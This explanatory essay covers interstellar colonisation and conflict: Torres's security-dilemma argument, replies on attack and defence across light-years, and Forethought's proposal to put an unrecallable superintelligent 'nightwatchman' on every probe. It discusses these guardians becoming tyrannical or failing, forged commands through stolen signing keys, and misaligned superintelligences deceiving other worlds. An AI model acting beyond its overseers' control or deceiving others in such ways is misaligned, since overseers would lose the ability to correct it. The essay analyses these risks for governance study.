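Suppose the farmers' descendants settle around other stars while Dov stays on his hill, as strong as ever. If one of Ben's descendants robs one of Ada's on a planet a thousand light-years away, Dov hears about it a thousand years later, and anyone he sends needs at least another thousand to arrive. More strength or intelligence would hardly help him, because nothing travels faster than light.

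### Why distance might mean war

The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that colonising space could make human extinction more likely. Torres published the argument in the journal *Futures* and retold it for the magazine Nautilus. It goes roughly like this:

1. Settlers will grow apart. Natural selection will change them on each new world, and technology will change their bodies and minds much faster. They will have their own languages, religions and governments. Some may come to doubt that the others are conscious, and so see nothing wrong with hurting them.
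2. Peoples who can't understand each other won't trust each other. If one of them builds defences, its neighbours may take these for preparations to attack and arm themselves too, even if everybody wants peace. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.
3. No common government can end the dilemma, because its police and courts would be too slow.
4. Threats of retaliation can't end it either. With billions of civilisations about, a victim may not know who attacked, and a strong enough weapon may leave nobody to hit back. Striking first then becomes tempting.

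Interstellar police would be slow to respond. If a war broke out around Gliese 581, a star about 20 light-years away, Earth would learn of it after 20 years, and a fleet travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to arrive. Gliese 581 is one of the nearer stars; the Andromeda galaxy, for comparison, is 2.5 million light-years away.

Torres concluded that people should put off colonising space for as long as they can. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher argued that Torres had shown at most that settlers couldn't rule out a catastrophic war. He expected distance to make war less likely, because people fight over things they both want, and settlers 200 light-years apart would share nothing and rarely hear from each other. That seems right for wars over resources. But in Torres's argument, a civilisation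 may attack simply because its neighbour might attack one day, which could happen as long as weapons can cross the distance.

The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He objected that Torres had lumped very different distances together. Messages cross the Solar System in minutes or hours. Between neighbouring stars they take years or decades, which he compared to the delays in ancient empires, and which would matter less to people with much longer lives. Only across a whole galaxy or between galaxies do the delays start to have the effects that Torres described. (Ancient empires coped by giving distant governors their own armies, and one of those governors, Julius Caesar, marched on Rome.)

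Ćirković also expected that people who no longer had biological bodies, for instance because they lived as software, would lose the aggression that natural selection gave their ancestors. This is the weakest part of his reply. Hobbes's farmers attack each other largely out of fear, and any agent that wants to go on existing can fear a neighbour able to destroy it, even if it has no animal instincts. Selection may also continue among machines, as it did among the farms in Chassang's simulation.

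He was more convincing about plunder. A raider has to cross light-years to fight a defender who has all his industry nearby and can destroy whatever the raider came for. Even if people had settled 99% of the galaxy's stars, at least a billion would still be free to settle. Fanatics could spread their beliefs more easily by radio. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart, which is one way to read Torres's talk of galaxy-destroying weapons, would take more energy than 3,000 suns would release if their entire mass were converted to energy. It would also take tens of millions of years, so the victims would have time to prepare.

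Finally, Ćirković found the argument repugnant. He argued that if diversity leads to war, governments should also suppress it on Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach, yet many of history's worst crimes came from attempts to make people alike. This is a fair objection to a protector who keeps everyone the same, but not to one who lets people differ and only stops them from attacking each other.

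### Attack and defence between the stars

If attacks across space usually fail, settlers have much less to fear from each other. Rob Wiblin (2026) of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who imagines two civilisations 2.5 million light-years apart. Each controls a whole galaxy and has the best technology that known physics allows. An attacker would have three kinds of weapon.

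If a civilisation could fire lasers powered by all its stars at a single point, they would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. The target would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But if the target is 2.5 million light-years away, the attacker sees where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway, but a space habitat that changes its speed by only one kilometre per second could be almost 17 light-years from its expected position when the beam arrives.

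**Missiles.** A missile can steer towards a moving target, but it is slower than light. At 90% of the speed of light, it arrives almost 280,000 years after the flash of its launch, so a defender who sees the flash has that long to prepare. The defender can also deflect the missile instead of destroying it. A sideways push of one metre per second, a year before impact, moves it about 32,000 kilometres off course, enough to miss an Earth-sized planet unless it can steer back.

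Invasion fleets have to slow down before they can land anybody. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that the ships must carry their braking fuel all the way and then point their exhaust at the enemy, probably for thousands of years. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship, the attacker has to bring ten tonnes up to speed for every tonne that arrives. Braking with magnetic sails would save fuel, but the drag would give off radiation that the defender could see.

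A civilisation scattered over billions of moving habitats could survive even a surprise attack. Millidge says attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Wiblin expects that whoever settles a galaxy first will keep it and that peace will mostly hold, though attackers who value destruction for its own sake may be an exception.

Much of this advantage comes from distance, and neighbouring stars are far closer together than neighbouring galaxies. Over ten light-years, defenders would have about 13 months' warning of the same missile, instead of 280,000 years. New settlements are also easy targets, with few sensors and everyone on one planet. The most efficient way to use a star's energy may be to surround it with machinery that can't dodge, in which case staying safe would mean using that energy less efficiently.

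Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expects attackers to win in the end. He points out that nuclear weapons could destroy a country within an hour that took many centuries to build. This shows that destroying is easier than building, but a defender who can dodge an attack has nothing to rebuild. Between mature civilisations, defence probably has the advantage, which increases with the distance between them. A young colony next to a strong neighbour may still be in danger.

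### What secure borders leave unsolved

Secure defence would remove most of the reason to strike first. It would also protect anyone doing harm behind their own defences. Forethought names three dangers that would remain.

The first settlers to reach a star may get to keep it, which gives everyone a reason to hurry, even though hurrying wastes energy. A ship that travels at 90% of the speed of light reaches a star 100 light-years away in about 111 years. At 99% it arrives ten years sooner but needs about 4.7 times as much energy. At 99.9% it saves less than one more year and needs about 3.5 times as much energy as at 99%. If all the competitors speed up together, they use the extra energy and nobody gets ahead. Forethought says it is unclear how much people could waste this way, but worries that such a race would favour agents with "locust" values, who aim only to acquire and consume more.

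A single settlement might also be able to destroy all the others. Stone lists several ways this could happen, with rough guesses at the odds. He is certain that armed, self-replicating probes are possible, and gives them a 75% chance of ending a galactic civilisation if somebody released them. He puts the chance that vacuum decay is physically possible at 50%, though that doesn't mean anyone could trigger it. He gives 20% to strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Ćirković's calculation of the energy needed to pull a galaxy apart doesn't rule out these dangers, because a chain reaction needs only enough energy to start it. Stone argues that with enough independent settlements and enough time, somebody will almost certainly start one, but this holds only if at least one of them is physically possible.

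The last danger is cruelty. Somebody could fill a star system with slaves or tortured minds, and nobody could rescue them if the system's defences were impenetrable.

### A guardian on every ship

In August 2026, Forethought published a proposal for requiring every probe that leaves the Solar System to carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. The proposal develops a passing remark in the AI 2040 scenario's supplement on space governance. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage in the new colony and block forbidden acts before they happened. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself on board, or in breach of the rules against racing. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

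This gets around Torres's third premise. The detective, the judge and the constable are all in the same star system as the crime, so Earth's distance no longer matters. It also meets one of Stone's requirements for any government able to prevent these disasters, which is that it must spread at least as fast as the settlers do. His other requirements include three that he says together basically describe God: knowing every route to catastrophe, seeing everyone who takes one, and having the power to stop them.

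The rule about departing probes has to be very strict. Suppose an unguarded ship escapes at 99% of the speed of light and the nightwatchman sends another after it ten years later at 99.9%. The pursuer needs 1,100 years to catch up, and by then the fugitives may have settled several stars and sent out ships of their own.

A nightwatchman could also enforce contracts over long distances. If Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy make a bargain and Andy breaks it, Earl will keep honouring it for about 2.5 million years before he finds out. If they had agreed to let Andy's nightwatchman enforce the bargain, it could intervene at once. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for things that benefit everyone, such as research or defence against aliens.

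Each nightwatchman would be too far away for anyone at home to restrain, like a Roman governor with his own army. The settlers couldn't restrain it either, since its job requires it to be stronger than they are. The plan therefore depends on people getting the machine right before it leaves.

### One failure in a billion

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be completely reliable. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If each had a nightwatchman with only a one-in-a-billion chance of ever failing, the expected number of failures would be

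100,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 100

Forethought considers billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, so the expected number of failures would be at least a million. To reduce the expected number to 0.01 in the Milky Way alone, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be one in ten trillion.

Whether 100 failures would matter depends on what they allowed. A hundred cruel tyrannies among 100 billion systems would be terrible for their victims, but still a far better record than any human government has achieved. If a failure let an unguarded ship escape, the nightwatchmen at nearby stars might contain it, but even one failure that let somebody trigger vacuum decay would be unacceptable. Most systems would probably never contain anyone who wanted to do that, but anyone who did would also try hardest to make the nightwatchman fail.

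An average of 100 failures can come about in very different ways. If the nightwatchmen fail independently, the chance of getting through without any failure is practically zero. If they are identical and can fail only through a flaw in their shared design, either all of them fail or none do. The average is still 100, but there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that anything goes wrong at all. (Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since each would face its own accidents and its own enemies.)

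Identical copies are therefore attractive, but Forethought concedes that they create a single point of vulnerability, because a bug in one is a bug in the rulers of every settled world. Varied designs would limit the damage, but they would also raise the chance that at least one design is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. One design used everywhere carries a 1% risk of disaster everywhere. With ten independent designs, each guarding a tenth of the systems, the chance that at least one is flawed is

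1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

As with the five protectors, whether ten designs are better than one depends on how much damage one of them can do alone. If the flaw turns nightwatchmen into tyrants, ten designs are better, because most of the galaxy would probably escape. But ten designs are nearly ten times as dangerous as one if the flaw lets vacuum decay through.

One way to ease this tension would be to put two machines of different designs in every star system and let either of them block a forbidden act. A saboteur would have to get past both, and the chance that both are flawed is 0.01% if their flaws are independent. But each machine would have to be strong enough to stop the other if it became tyrannical, and the settlers could get caught in the fight.

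### What the settlers would give up

Forethought accepts that its plan would lock in a code of rules that nobody could easily escape. Because the code protects property, it could also make permanent whatever division of the stars people started with. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to this in the AI 2040 scenario, where the distribution of wealth before advanced AI carries over into permanent rights to cosmic resources. Forethought responds to the general worry about lock-in by arguing that people should settle the final code only after careful reflection, and that other plans, such as filling the universe with a single kind of bliss or letting one very wise AI make every important decision, would lock in more.

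The settlers would also live under fairly extensive surveillance. If someone could build a starship or a superweapon in a garage, the nightwatchman would have to monitor every garage.

To limit these drawbacks, Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every star they can reach and the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect each other. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest, and most of the lives ever lived might come after that point. According to a comment on Stone's essay, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, will become isolated 100 to 150 billion years from now, or after about ten times the present age of the universe. Gravity holds the Local Group together, so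 its galaxies would remain a danger to each other even then. Forethought acknowledges that switching off would also end the protection against cruelty.

Nobody could recall the nightwatchmen, so Forethought is right to support them only if there are strong guarantees that they would enforce nothing beyond the narrow code. They also couldn't protect against aliens, who might trigger vacuum decay without having agreed to carry a nightwatchman.

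### Orders from millions of light-years away

If the code turns out to be wrong, somebody has to be able to change it. Forethought would leave this to "legitimate authorities", but doesn't explain how the nightwatchmen would recognise one or choose between two that disagree.

A vote by everyone in the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years if officials counted the ballots at its centre. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so ballots from the rim would take 50,000 years to arrive and the result would take as long to get back. A vote that included Andromeda would take about five million years, and the people who had to live with the result might want something quite different from what the voters had wanted.

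Forged orders are a danger too. Nightwatchmen could guard against them by ignoring messages without a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. But anyone who stole the key could command every nightwatchman in the galaxy, and its owners would have to protect it for millions of years. Keeping ten keys at ten different stars and requiring seven of them for any change would be safer, because a thief would have to steal seven keys. However, any four keyholders could permanently block all changes if they refused to sign or died out.

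Genuine orders can conflict as well. Suppose Earth bans an experiment and Andromeda, which hasn't heard about the ban, votes to allow it. Nightwatchmen near Earth receive the ban first and Andromeda's permission 2.5 million years later, while those in Andromeda receive them in the opposite order. If every nightwatchman obeys the latest order to arrive, those near Earth will eventually allow the experiment and those in Andromeda will ban it, the opposite of what each population wanted.

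A rule that ignores the order of arrival would avoid this. Every nightwatchman could enforce every ban that any recognised authority had issued, and all nightwatchmen would have the same list once all the messages had arrived. But the list could only get longer, and if the authorities were cautious, very little might still be legal after a million years. To lift a ban, an authority could announce a date far enough ahead for everyone's objections to arrive first. If Andromeda had a say, the date would have to be at least five million years ahead.

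Warnings about new dangers are easier to handle, because a nightwatchman can check the physics instead of trusting the sender, but they may still come too late. If somebody in Andromeda discovers how to trigger vacuum decay, the warning takes 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, where somebody else may have made the same discovery long before. So it makes sense to delay settlement until technology is nearly mature, as Forethought suggests, because the nightwatchmen could then know most of the dangers before they leave home.

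Listening to messages has its own risks. *Space settlement and the time of perils* considers misaligned superintelligences that trick other planets into listening, and suggests that worlds which managed to cut off communication might survive indefinitely. A nightwatchman that waits for updates can't cut itself off completely, but it could accept only short messages in a fixed format, which would give a liar fewer ways to deceive it.

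### Expanding in stages

One reader of Forethought's proposal suggested that people experiment before leaving the Solar System. They would receive their share of the universe in stages, each increasing their resources about tenfold, and pause after each stage to see what had gone wrong.

The early steps would take place within the Solar System, where mistakes are easiest to correct because news of a faulty nightwatchman arrives within hours and its neighbours could still overpower it. The next step might be at a few stars within 20 light-years, where people could learn how the machines handle old news and conflicting orders. A thousand years of testing would be a short delay compared with the billions of years that many stars will continue to shine.

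The tests would find common faults but could not rule out rare ones. If a thousand habitats ran for a thousand years without a failure, that would show only that each habitat's yearly risk of failure is probably below about three in a million. At that rate, 100 billion systems could still have 300,000 failures a year. Small trials also can't show what happens to settlements that have been out of touch for a million years.

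Staged expansion works only if nobody leaves early. Slow ships are not much of a problem because, as Stone points out, later ships can overtake them. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light takes 2,000 years to reach a star 20 light-years away. A ship travelling at half the speed of light could leave 1,900 years later and still arrive 60 years before it. But a ship that leaves at close to the speed of light is practically impossible to catch. People would therefore need a reliable way to stop such launches while they were still testing the machines meant to stop them.
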